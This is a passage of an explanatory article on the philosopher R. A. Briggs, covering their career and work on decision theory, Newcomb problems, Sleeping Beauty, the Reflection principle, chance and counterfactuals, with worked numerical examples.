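# R. A. Briggs: career and work on decision theory, chance and conditionals

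## Education, university posts and collaborators, 2003 to 2026

R. A. Briggs is a philosopher who works on decision theory, formal epistemology and metaphysics, and has been a professor at the University of Chicago since 2024. Decision theory studies how to choose when one does not know what will happen, and formal epistemology uses probability and logic to study what one should believe. In metaphysics, Briggs has written mostly about time, causation and objective probability. The university also lists personal identity and gender among their interests. Briggs published their earlier papers as Rachael Briggs, and the Chicago department uses the name Ray Briggs.

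Briggs took a BA in philosophy at Syracuse University in 2003 and went on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a presidential fellowship. Their supervisor there was Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher of language and logic whose work on "if" sentences helped to start one of the main theories of rational choice. Briggs received their doctorate in 2009. In their dissertation, *Partial belief and expert testimony* (Briggs 2009), they asked when a person should not defer to an expert or another source of information. They also asked how closely the theory of belief is tied to metaphysics, ethics and decision theory, a question that has interested them ever since. The three chapters cover chance, trust in one's own future opinions and a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, subjects on which Briggs also published papers in 2009 and 2010.

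According to Briggs's curriculum vitae, they were giving talks in Canberra by 2006, and in 2007 they taught a course on the philosophy of modern physics at the University of Queensland with the physicist Gerard Milburn. When Briggs finished at MIT, they turned down a Canada Research Chair at the University of British Columbia and a fellowship at New York University, and took a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Sydney (2009–2012). They spent part of 2011 at New York University as a visiting assistant professor, and taught a graduate seminar on decision theory there.

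From 2012 to 2015 Briggs was a research fellow at the Australian National University in Canberra, and from 2012 to 2014 also held a fellowship at Griffith University in Queensland. An earlier version of Briggs's curriculum vitae lists a 2013 paper with David Kielpinski and Howard Wiseman on the control of quantum systems, a subject very different from those of the other papers listed.

Two Australian Research Council grants began in 2013. One funded the project *Decision Theory in Crisis*. According to the Australian National University's record, Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, led the project, with Briggs and the metaphysician Daniel Nolan as co-investigators. They argued that philosophers have many competing accounts of how beliefs and desires determine what a person should do, and that all of them face serious problems. They planned to make progress by drawing on recent work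 on conditionals and causation. Briggs dates the grant 2013 to 2015, but the university's record runs to September 2017, two years after Briggs left.

The other grant, an award for early-career researchers, was for a project called "Wellbeing, Preferences, and Basic Goods". Briggs published a paper in the same area in 2015. If wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers, it is hard to say whether one person is better off than another, since no single set of preferences covers them both. Briggs argues in the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their papers, that the same problem arises within one life when an experience changes a person so deeply that their preferences before and after do not match.

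Briggs was briefly an associate professor at the University of Queensland in 2015, then moved to Stanford University as a full professor the same year. They stayed until 2024, teaching decision theory, voting, measurement theory, several kinds of logic and a course on transfeminism. From 2013 to 2023 they were also the area editor for formal epistemology at the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. They moved to the University of Chicago in 2024. As of 2026, the university's *Ray Briggs* page still lists them as professor in the Department of Philosophy and the College.

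Since 2019 Briggs has co-hosted the syndicated American radio programme *Philosophy Talk*, now with Joshua Landy of Stanford. An Audible listing shows "Josh and Ray" presenting it in March 2026. From 2023 the programme had a federal grant for a series on women philosophers. According to the programme, the government terminated the grant in April 2025.

### Collaborators

About a third of Briggs's papers have co-authors. Briggs wrote three articles with Graeme Forbes between 2012 and 2019 on the view that the past and present exist and the future does not. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew published an argument in 2020 for the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Briggs also wrote a 2014 chapter with Fabrizio Cariani, Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson on coherence, or what it takes for a set of beliefs to fit together, in one person and in a group.

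In 2012 Briggs and Nolan, who were also partners on the grant, proposed a repair to "tracking" theories of knowledge, which say that a person knows something only if their belief follows the truth. The usual versions rest on counterfactuals, conditionals about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. They require that if the claim had been false, the person would not have believed it. Briggs and Nolan replaced the counterfactuals with the person's dispositions and showed that this solves three familiar problems.

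Briggs and Nolan's best-known joint paper, *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (2015), is about ethics. It combines three views that each have serious defenders: that one ought to produce the greatest wellbeing, that wellbeing should be added up person by person, and that someone who will later split into several people was several people all along. Suppose that six diners have one slice of pie each, that a first slice is worth 32 units of happiness to anyone and each further slice half the one before, and that one diner will be divided into a hundred people next week. On these views, the other five must give that diner their slices. They lose 160 units between them, but the diner already counts as a hundred people, who gain 31 units each, or 3,100 in total. Briggs and Nolan thought that believers in maximising wellbeing should either accept this conclusion or change what they add up,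 for instance by counting momentary stages of people instead of whole persons.

In their book *What Even Is Gender?* (2023), Briggs and B. R. George argued that "what is gender?" is the wrong question, because the word does not refer to any one thing. In place of "gender identity" they proposed "gender feels", a person's various attitudes towards sexed biology, gendered behaviour and categories such as woman and man. These attitudes need not match, so someone may think of himself as a man and have no objection to wearing a dress.

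### Credence, expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The "partial belief" in the dissertation's title is belief that comes in degrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia may be more confident that Vienna is the capital of Austria than that it has more people than Budapest. A credence is such a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.

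Briggs wrote the encyclopedia's entry on how credences should guide choice in 2014 and updated it in 2023. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, they start with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. The walker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a value, or utility, of 5; getting wet has 0; and walking dry with free hands has 10. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

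EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P_A(o) × U(o)

U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that one does A. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since it yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The order of preference alone does not settle the choice. Briggs changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The gaps between the utilities must therefore represent how much more the walker minds one outcome than another. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to the choice.

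Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning E, one's new credence in A should be one's old credence in A given E, which is the old credence in A and E together divided by the old credence in E. Suppose the walker, with the original utilities, gave credence 0.12 to rain with a rising barometer and 0.32 to a dry day with a rising barometer, and now sees the barometer rise. The new credence in rain is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27. Leaving the umbrella at home is now worth about 7.3, against 5 for taking it.

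The meaning of "the probability of an outcome if one does A" is clear in the umbrella example, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor tells the walker anything about it. Decision theorists disagree about cases where an act is evidence about something it cannot affect. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one has chosen them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would bring about, ignoring what choosing them merely indicates.

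A Newcomb problem is a choice in which a person's act is evidence about a state of the world that it does not cause, so evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) can disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces a closed box and an open box containing $1,000, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already guessed the choice, and for each choice the guess is right 99% of the time. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected them to take both.

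| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If each dollar counts for one unit of utility, someone who follows EDT weights each payoff by the probability of the prediction given the act. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT favours one box. In Briggs's version, the predictor is right 90% of the time, which makes one box worth $900,000 and both worth $101,000. With these prizes, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

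Someone who follows CDT starts from the fact that the money is already either in the box or not, and has some credence x that it is there. For them, taking one box is worth x × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more. The difference doesn't depend on x or on the predictor's accuracy, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the prediction was.

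The case against causal decision theory is that people who take one box tend to end up rich, while people who take both do not. Defenders reply that the set-up rewards irrational choosers, and that a person who took both boxes and found only $1,000 would have had nothing if they had left the open box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* records a compromise that some defenders offer, which is that it is rational to train oneself beforehand to be someone who takes one box, though the act itself remains irrational. This only helps people who learn of the problem before the prediction.

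In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility, Briggs describes a difficulty for EDT. Unlike CDT, it requires people to assign probabilities to their own acts, because it uses the probability of an outcome given an act. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that a person who is still freely deciding should not assign probabilities to their own decision.

The dispute also arises without a fantastical predictor. Suppose that a medical condition causes both an illness and a liking for some harmless pleasure. Indulging is then bad news about one's health but does not damage it. A follower of EDT may abstain to avoid the bad news, while a follower of CDT sees no reason to. Two prisoners who know that they think alike face a similar problem when deciding whether to cooperate with each other, since each one's choice is a sign of what the other will do but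 does not influence it.

Briggs's supervisor, Stalnaker, contributed to the causal approach. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, he suggested calculating expected utility from the probabilities of counterfactuals, such as "if I took both boxes, there would be a million dollars in the closed one". Since the choice does not affect the prediction, that counterfactual is exactly as probable as the million being there, and the calculation favours taking both boxes. On this approach, a theory of choice depends on a theory of when counterfactuals are true, and sometimes none of the counterfactuals it needs is true. Briggs gives the example of someone who turns down a bet on a coin toss, so the coin is never tossed. It might have landed either way, and nothing makes it true that it would have landed one way rather than the other. Lewis and others addressed this problem by using chance,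 which is objective probability in the world, such as an atom's probability of decaying within an hour. If someone had tossed the coin, it would have had a one-in-two chance of landing heads, which is enough to put a value on the bet.

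## Self-trust, Sleeping Beauty and rules of choice, 2009 to 2010

Three of Briggs's early papers are about people who must take account of what they will think or do at another time. Briggs gave talks on all three between 2006 and 2008, while a doctoral student. Two of the papers appeared in the *Philosophical Review*, and both were chosen for a yearly anthology of the ten best articles in philosophy.

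### Trusting one's future opinions

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their future selves as experts. Someone who knows that tomorrow they will have a credence of 0.7 in rain at the weekend should have a credence of 0.7 today. His Reflection principle is:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

Cr0 is a person's present credence, Cr1 is their credence at a later time, and the vertical line means "given that". A person who does not know what they will think should average the credences they might come to have, weighted by how likely each one is.

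The principle fails for people who have reason to distrust their later opinions. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) sorted the counterexamples into six types. In one, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure they will take it should not believe now that they can fly. In another, from William Talbott, a person is eating spaghetti and expects to forget the meal. Later they will remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten, so their credence that they ate it tonight will be 0.1. Under Reflection, they should already have that credence while they are eating.

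Van Fraassen had defended Reflection with a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own credences but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks they are 50% likely to take LSQ, and has a credence of 0.01 that they could fly if they took it. A bookmaker offers them three bets, each at a price they think fair at the time.

| Bet | Result if they take the drug | Result if they do not |
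|---|---|---|
| Now: sell for 1 cent a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly, void unless they take the drug | +$0.01 | $0 |
| Now: stake 49 cents at even odds that they will take the drug | +$0.49 | −$0.49 |
| Once drugged: buy for 99 cents a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly | −$0.99 | no bet |
| Total | −$0.49 | −$0.49 |

The table shows the case where they can't fly. If they could, they would pay out $1 on one ticket, collect $1 on the other, and still lose 49 cents.

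The standard betting argument for conditionalization has the same structure as the argument for Reflection, with a piece of evidence in place of the future credence, so if the argument for Reflection is unsound, the argument for conditionalization looks doubtful too. Christensen was willing to reject all Dutch book arguments that spread their bets over time. He thought a person's beliefs at different times need be no more consistent than the beliefs of two different people. Briggs replied that this would make inference and planning impossible, and that a person's earlier and later selves should be more coherent with each other than two strangers are.

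Briggs's own solution was to distinguish incoherence from what they called self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not raining has incoherent beliefs, because there is no possible world where both are true. Someone who believes that they hold both of those beliefs is merely self-doubting. They must be wrong about either the weather or their own mind, but there are possible worlds where they do hold both beliefs.

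Briggs proposed identifying which defect a Dutch book exposes by holding the person's bets fixed and asking how those bets would turn out in other possible worlds, including worlds where the person would not have made them. Bets that lose in every world reveal incoherence. If the person in the table never takes the drug, they make only the two early bets. In a world where they did take it, those two bets would have earned them 50 cents. The Dutch book for Reflection therefore reveals only self-doubt, which is reasonable in someone who may be about to take LSQ.

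When Briggs applied the test to conditionalization, they assumed that people cannot mistake their evidence, and counted only worlds that agree with what the person has learned. The bets lose in all of those worlds. The distinction between conditionalization and Reflection depends heavily on that assumption, since the two sets of bets are otherwise alike. Briggs also gave a less technical reason for the distinction, which they credited to Patrick Maher. A person who takes LSQ fails to conditionalize, whereas a person can violate Reflection just by thinking that they might take it.

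The corrected rule, Qualified Reflection, keeps van Fraassen's formula but applies it only to someone who is certain of two things: that they will conditionalize, and that the evidence they conditionalize on will be true. Few people are certain of either, so Briggs added a version for everyone else, Distorted Reflection:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects the later credence r to be too high, given the evidence they will have. For example, a magician named Persi will report how a fair coin landed. A listener is 90% sure that Persi knows, but expects him to be so persuasive that hearing "heads" will make them certain of heads. A report of heads supports a credence of only 0.95, because Persi has a 90% chance of knowing and a 5% chance of guessing correctly without knowing. D is therefore 0.05, and the listener's credence in heads, given that they will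 later be certain of it, should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. With LSQ, D equals the amount the drug adds to the person's credence that they can fly, so that credence stays the same. D can also be zero by luck, when someone expects to make mistakes but thinks their credence is as likely to be too low as too high.

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms, so nobody with coherent credences can reject it. Briggs compared its usefulness to that of Bayes's theorem, which expresses a hard-to-calculate quantity in terms of easier ones. It doesn't determine how far people should trust themselves. Some readers will dislike at least one consequence of Qualified Reflection. A scientist in a small town believes they have made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, for good reasons. Briggs held that if this scientist expects to receive true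 evidence and respond to it soundly, they should lower their credence now.

Anna Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objected that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict and counts some people who are only self-doubting as incoherent. If that is right, the test can't rescue the argument for conditionalization. The counterexamples to Reflection have fared better, although Mahtani thought many of them needed adjusting. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, a later paper that cites Briggs for them, most philosophers now regard unqualified Reflection as implausible. Spohn (2023) extended the principle to a person's past opinions.

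### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday night researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she does not know which day it is. What should her credence in heads be?

"Halfers" answer one half, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, so waking seems to teach her nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer one third, because only a third of the wakings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. If Beauty is a thirder, she has to violate the Reflection principle, because on Sunday her credence in heads is one half, though she knows that on Monday it will be one third.

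In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), first written as the third chapter of their dissertation, Briggs argued that the right answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem depends on the right theory of choice. They concluded that a follower of causal decision theory should be a thirder and a follower of evidential decision theory should be a halfer.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays 11 if the coin landed heads and costs 6 if it landed tails. The offer is the same every time, so the bookmaker needs no information that she lacks. If she always accepts, she gains 11 on heads but loses 12 on tails, because she makes the losing bet twice. As a policy, accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 12 = −0.5, so she should decline.

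A follower of CDT counts only the effects of accepting the bet at this waking, because Beauty's present choice does not affect what she does at the other waking, if there is one. If her credence in heads is one half, she values the bet at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 6 = +2.5 and accepts. If it is one third, she values the bet at (1/3) × 11 − (2/3) × 6 = −0.33 and declines.

A follower of EDT reasons that her two wakings are exactly alike, so accepting now is a sign that she accepts both times. She therefore counts a loss of 12 on tails. With a credence of one half in heads, she gets −0.5, which matches the value of the policy. With a credence of one third, she gets (1/3) × 11 − (2/3) × 12 = −4.33. She declines in this case too, but she now gives heads too little weight, which can lead her to the wrong choice when the prizes are different.

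| | Credence in heads of one half | Credence in heads of one third |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | accepts if the prize is more than the stake | accepts if the prize is more than twice the stake |
| EDT | accepts if the prize is more than twice the stake | accepts if the prize is more than four times the stake |

As a policy, the bet is worth taking when the prize is more than twice the stake. Only the halfer who follows EDT and the thirder who follows CDT bet this way, and a bookmaker can exploit the other two. On Sunday, every Beauty will accept an even bet of 11.5 on tails. A halfer who follows CDT will then take the 11-to-6 bet whenever she wakes. She nets 11 − 11.5 on heads and 11.5 − 12 on tails, so she loses 0.5 either way. For the thirder who follows EDT, the bookmaker reverses the bets. She stakes 12.5 on heads on Sunday, then at each waking takes a bet that pays 6 on tails and costs 13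 on heads, and she also loses 0.5 either way.

Briggs supported the same pairing with an argument from accuracy, which is how close a set of credences is to the truth. Under the Brier score, a credence of x in heads has a penalty of (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if it landed tails. Beauty has that credence twice if the coin landed tails, so the credence with the lowest expected penalty depends on whether one totals the penalties or averages them per waking. The expected total is 0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x², which is lowest when x is one third. The expected average is 0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × x², which is lowest when x is one half.

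Halfers can escape the Dutch book only by following EDT, which many philosophers find unacceptable. In an online essay, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Wolfgang Schwarz works through a similar bet and rejects this escape because he thinks Beauty should not follow EDT at all. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, goes further with a variant of the experiment in which followers of EDT accept a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument also assumes that Beauty's act is evidence about what she would do at wakings where her information is different but symmetrical.

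Others deny that the answer depends on a theory of choice. Preprints on the PhilSci Archive include a 2024 paper by Lennart Ackermans, subtitled *Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder*, and a 2026 paper called *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*.

### Choice as a vote among future selves

The Sleeping Beauty paper leaves open which theory of choice is right. In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), Briggs argued that no theory gets every case right, and that this is not a coincidence. They considered EDT, CDT and a newer rule, which they called benchmark theory (BT), from Ralph Wedgwood's *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*. Wedgwood wanted to stay as close as possible to CDT while avoiding some recent counterexamples to it.

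Let K stand for a possible state of the world that the person's act does not affect, and u(A, K) for the utility of doing A in that state. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes CDT in this form, and the other two rules fit it as well. Each adds up the following quantity over all the states K:

- EDT: P(K | A) × u(A, K)
- CDT: P(K) × u(A, K)
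- BT: P(K | A) × [u(A, K) − b(K)]

The benchmark b(K) is a standard for what one could hope to achieve in state K. In a simple version, it is the average utility of the options available in that state. Bassett (2015), in *A critique of benchmark theory*, describes the idea as judging an act in a given state only against the other acts available in that state. Under BT, an act therefore gets no credit for merely signalling that one is in a lucky state. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes beats the benchmark by $500 whatever the predictor did, and taking one box falls $500 short, so BT, like CDT, favours taking both boxes.

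Each rule seems to go wrong in some cases. For EDT, these are medical Newcomb problems, such as one in which a condition causes both an illness and a taste for some harmless pleasure. Suppose the pleasure is worth 1 and the illness −100. Suppose also that people who indulge have an 80% chance of having the condition, people who abstain have a 20% chance, and the chooser's current credence that they have it is 0.5. EDT recommends abstaining, even though abstaining does not improve the person's health.

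Andy Egan published cases against CDT in 2007. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. A world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, his own death −100, and leaving things as they are 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press the button, so his credence would rise to 0.9 if he pressed and fall to 0.04 if he refrained. Under CDT, he should press, because the theory uses his current credence of 0.05.

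BT goes wrong in the following case, while the other two rules do not. A person must choose between two envelopes filled by a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If the predictor expected the person to take the red one, it contains $100 and the blue one $90. If the predictor expected blue, the red one is empty and the blue one contains $20. The person is already 90% confident that the predictor expected red. BT recommends blue because blue's $20 advantage if the predictor expected blue is larger than red's $10 advantage if the predictor expected red. But people who take the red envelope usually get $100, compared with $20 for those who take the blue one.

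| Options | EDT | CDT | BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indulge / abstain | −79 / −20 | −49 / −50 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| Press / refrain | −89 / 0 | 4.5 / 0 | −44.5 / −2.8 |
| Red / blue | 99 / 20.7 | 90 / 83 | 4.85 / 9.85 |

Briggs's diagnosis begins from a slogan of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey: "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen." Before Paul decides, he might become either of two people, one who has pressed or one who has refrained. They have different evidence, so they may disagree about which act was better. Briggs treats them as voters, and a rule of choice as a way of counting their votes. They are also the candidates, since the decision settles which of them will exist.

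In the medical case, both future selves think that indulging is better by 1, because neither believes that it affects the illness. EDT recommends against indulging despite this unanimous vote, because it compares only how well off each self expects to be and favors the one that expects to be better off.

CDT lets the selves vote on both options but weights each vote by how likely that self is to exist. Paul's credences imply only about a 1% chance that he will press, so the vote of the self who has pressed, and thinks it a disaster, gets almost no weight. When there are only two options, BT gives the two selves equal weight and counts how strongly each prefers one option to the other. In the envelope case, the self with the blue envelope prefers blue by 19.7 and the self with the red one prefers red by 9.7, so BT favors blue.

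According to the *Volume XXX Introduction* of The Philosopher's Annual, Briggs set two conditions that a good rule of choice should meet. The Pareto condition requires that if some future selves prefer one act to another and none prefers the reverse, the person should share that preference. Self-sovereignty requires that a choice between two acts depend only on what the person would believe and desire after doing each of them. Briggs argued that no fully general rule can meet both conditions.

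An example with three boxes shows why. A predictor who is never wrong has filled them according to which box the person will take.

| | Predictor expected box 1 | Predictor expected box 2 | Predictor expected box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Take box 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Take box 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The self who has taken box 1 prefers it to box 2, by 1 to 0, and the self who has taken box 2 also prefers box 1, by 2 to 1. The self who has taken box 3 disagrees, but that opinion does not count under self-sovereignty. The verdict must be the same as if all three agreed, so the Pareto condition ranks box 1 above box 2. The same reasoning ranks box 2 above box 3, and box 3 above box 1. The person's preferences are therefore cyclic, and whichever box they take, they should have preferred another.

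In the thread *‘Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes’* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that many voting paradoxes disappear once voters can say how strongly they prefer a candidate. That does not help with the three boxes, where both relevant selves agree in every comparison. Another reader thought that Jeffrey's slogan would justify taking a drug that makes people glad they took it. A defender of the paper answered that Briggs was concerned mainly with choices that change what a person believes, not what they want.

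The published criticism of benchmark theory (BT) is broadly in line with Briggs's argument. With three or more options, the benchmark for a state depends on all of them, so a third option can affect how BT ranks the other two. Bassett argued that BT is committed both to accepting and to rejecting the principle that such irrelevant alternatives should make no difference. He also criticised Wedgwood's rule that people should leave certain inferior options out of the calculation, and offered a counterexample of his own. Arif Ahmed attacked the basis of Briggs's case against CDT in a 2010 preprint subtitled *Egan Cases Don't Work*.

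Briggs did not think the impossibility result mattered much in practice, because of an older argument known as the tickle defense. If a medical condition leads people to indulge, it presumably does so by giving them a desire, or "tickle", that they can notice before they act. Noticing the desire is already evidence that they have the condition, and their choice then adds no further evidence. If their credence that they have the condition is now 0.8, it stays at 0.8 whatever they do. EDT then values indulging at −79 and abstaining at −80, so it now recommends indulging, as CDT and BT do.

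More generally, when an act gives a person no new information about the state of the world, P(K | A) equals P(K). EDT and CDT then have the same formula, and BT subtracts the same amount from every option, which leaves their order unchanged. The future selves all share the same beliefs, so they vote unanimously if they also share the same desires. Briggs argued that most decisions are like this. The defense is weaker against a predictor who can detect something that the chooser cannot find by introspection, because the act would then still give the chooser new information.

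## Chance, counterfactuals and the future, 2009 to 2017

The causal decision theory that David Lewis and others developed relies on chances and counterfactuals. Between 2009 and 2017, Briggs published several papers on what makes claims about chance, counterfactuals and the future true. Much of this work responds to Humean Supervenience, Lewis's picture of the world.

### The big bad bug

Humean Supervenience is the thesis that the arrangement of particular local facts across space and time, such as the mass or charge at each point, fixes the laws, chances and causes. Lewis named it after David Hume, who denied that there are necessary connections between separate things. If the thesis is true, two worlds with the same local facts must also have the same chances.

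Lewis also proposed a rule for how chance should guide belief, the Principal Principle. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, gives a version that one can write as:

Cr(A | Ch(A) = x and E) = x

Cr is a person's credence, Ch is chance, and E is any admissible evidence, roughly evidence that bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a chance of one half of landing heads should have a credence of one half in heads, unless they have already seen it land.

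Lewis found that the principle conflicts with Humean Supervenience, and called the conflict the "big bad bug". It can arise in a world whose whole history consists of two coin tosses, if the chance of heads is simply the proportion of heads in that history. Lewis's own theory of chance was more elaborate, but it has the same problem.

| History | Chance of heads |
|---|---|
| Two heads | 1 |
| One head and one tail, in either order | 1/2 |
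| Two tails | 0 |

Suppose a person learns that the chance of heads is 1/2. The tosses are independent, so the chance of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and under the Principal Principle the person should have a credence of 1/4 in two heads. But two heads would have made the chance of heads 1, so two heads are impossible given that the chance is 1/2, and the person's credence should be 0.

Philosophers call two heads an "undermining" future in this example. It has some chance of happening, but if it happened, the chances would have been different. The standard repair is Lewis's New Principle. Leaving aside other evidence, it is:

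Cr(A | T) = Ch(A | T)

Here T, the correct theory of chance for the world, gives heads a chance of one half. T is true only if there is exactly one head, and T gives that outcome a chance of 1/2. The chance of two heads together with T is 0, so the credence in two heads is 0 / (1/2) = 0, and the contradiction disappears. The credence that the first toss lands heads is still one half. In a longer history, the two principles give nearly the same credences. With 100 tosses and a chance of one half, the credence that the first two land heads is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 0.247, where the old principle gives 0.25.

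Two papers criticize the repair. The calculation above needed a chance for the theory of chance itself, and *The Principal Principle and Theories of Chance* treats this requirement as a new puzzle that the usual framework cannot solve. In *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, Finn (2014) argued that Lewis had misdiagnosed the problem with undermining and that the bug remains.

Others deny that there was a contradiction. Vranas restricts Humean Supervenience to worlds like ours. If there are other worlds where chances do not depend on frequencies, two heads are compatible with a chance of one half, and the credence need not be 0. Roberts, in *Undermining Undermined*, argues that Humean Supervenience never needed repair, even if it is a necessary truth.

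Briggs thought that the bug was a more serious problem for Humeans than many philosophers had realised. In *The Anatomy of the Big Bad Bug* (2009), they took Humean Supervenience to be necessary if true, and knowable without evidence. On that reading, nobody can escape the contradiction by appealing to stranger worlds.

Briggs's other 2009 paper on the bug, *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, is about philosophers who kept Lewis's sparse picture of the world but gave up realism about laws and chances. John Halpin made laws and chances depend on a perspective, and Barry Ward treated talk of chance as a way of expressing an attitude. Briggs argued that no such strategy can work, because the problem comes from the sparse picture and not from realism. The example of the two tosses suggests why. Suppose that calling the chance "one half" only expresses a willingness to bet at even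 odds. If the proportion of heads in the whole history determines whether that attitude is correct, two heads still make it incorrect.

According to PhilPeople, Briggs's survey *The Metaphysics of Chance* (2010) included the question of whether there are any objective chances. In a later talk at the Australian National University, *Fictionalism About Chance*, Briggs proposed that there are none, but that people are justified in adopting a fiction in which there are. Physicists, evolutionary biologists and insurers all find chance useful, and Briggs wanted to explain this without accepting that chances exist. The proposal is compatible with the 2009 paper, which argued only that giving up real chances doesn't save Lewis's picture. A fictionalist still has to explain why anyone's credences should match chances that do not exist.

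### Counterfactuals as interventions

On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. In the handbook chapter *Conditionals*, Briggs illustrates a well-known difficulty with an incident from 1983. A Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer who saw the alarm, Stanislav Petrov, did not tell his superiors. It seems true that if he had told them, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he told them and the telephone failed looks much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war does. Lewis responded to the difficulty by ranking which similarities matter most.

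Causal models avoid the need for such a ranking. Computer scientists, among them Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, did much to develop them. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how some depend on others. In a standard example, a court may order an execution (C), the captain may signal (S), two executioners may shoot (X and Y), and the prisoner may die (D). Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

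- S = C
- X = S
- Y = S
- D = 1 if X = 1 or Y = 1, and otherwise D = 0

Suppose the court gives the order, so every variable is 1. To find out what would have happened if X had not shot, one makes an intervention, replacing the equation X = S with X = 0 and leaving the others alone. The captain still signals, Y still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Seeing that X had not shot, by contrast, would be evidence that the captain had not signalled.

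Earlier versions of this method handled only antecedents (the "if" parts) that give particular values to particular variables, such as "if X had shot and Y had not". "If X or Y had not shot" does not identify a single equation to replace. In *Interventionist Counterfactuals* (2012), Briggs solved this with an idea from the philosopher Kit Fine. One lists the states that would make the antecedent true and performs the intervention that corresponds to each of them. The counterfactual is true if its consequent (the "then" part) holds after every one. For "if X or Y had not shot", there are three:

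| Intervention | X | Y | Prisoner dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X does not shoot | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Y does not shoot | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Neither shoots | 0 | 0 | no |

"If X or Y had not shot, the prisoner would have died anyway" is therefore false, because the prisoner survives when neither shoots.

On this account, replacing an antecedent with a logically equivalent one can change whether a counterfactual is true. "If X had not shot, Y still would have" is true, because stopping X has no effect on Y. "X did not shoot" is logically equivalent to "either X did not shoot and Y did, or neither of them shot". But with the longer antecedent, one of the interventions stops both executioners, so the counterfactual is false. Briggs allowed substitution only between sentences made true by exactly the same states.

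Restricting substitution let Briggs keep the inference from "if it rains or snows, the bus will be late" to "if it rains, the bus will be late", which seems valid. Most philosophers had rejected that inference because, combined with free substitution, it leads to absurd results. For example, one could argue from "if this match were struck, it would light" to "if this match were soaked and struck, it would light". In *Conditionals*, however, Briggs gives an apparent counterexample to the inference. Someone who can afford only one trip might truly say, "If I visit Disneyland or Graceland, I'll visit Graceland." It does not follow that if they visit Disneyland, they will visit Graceland.

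Briggs's account also conflicts with modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer C from A and "if A, then C". With every variable at 1, consider this argument:

1. If X had shot, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died.
2. X shot.
3. So if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died.

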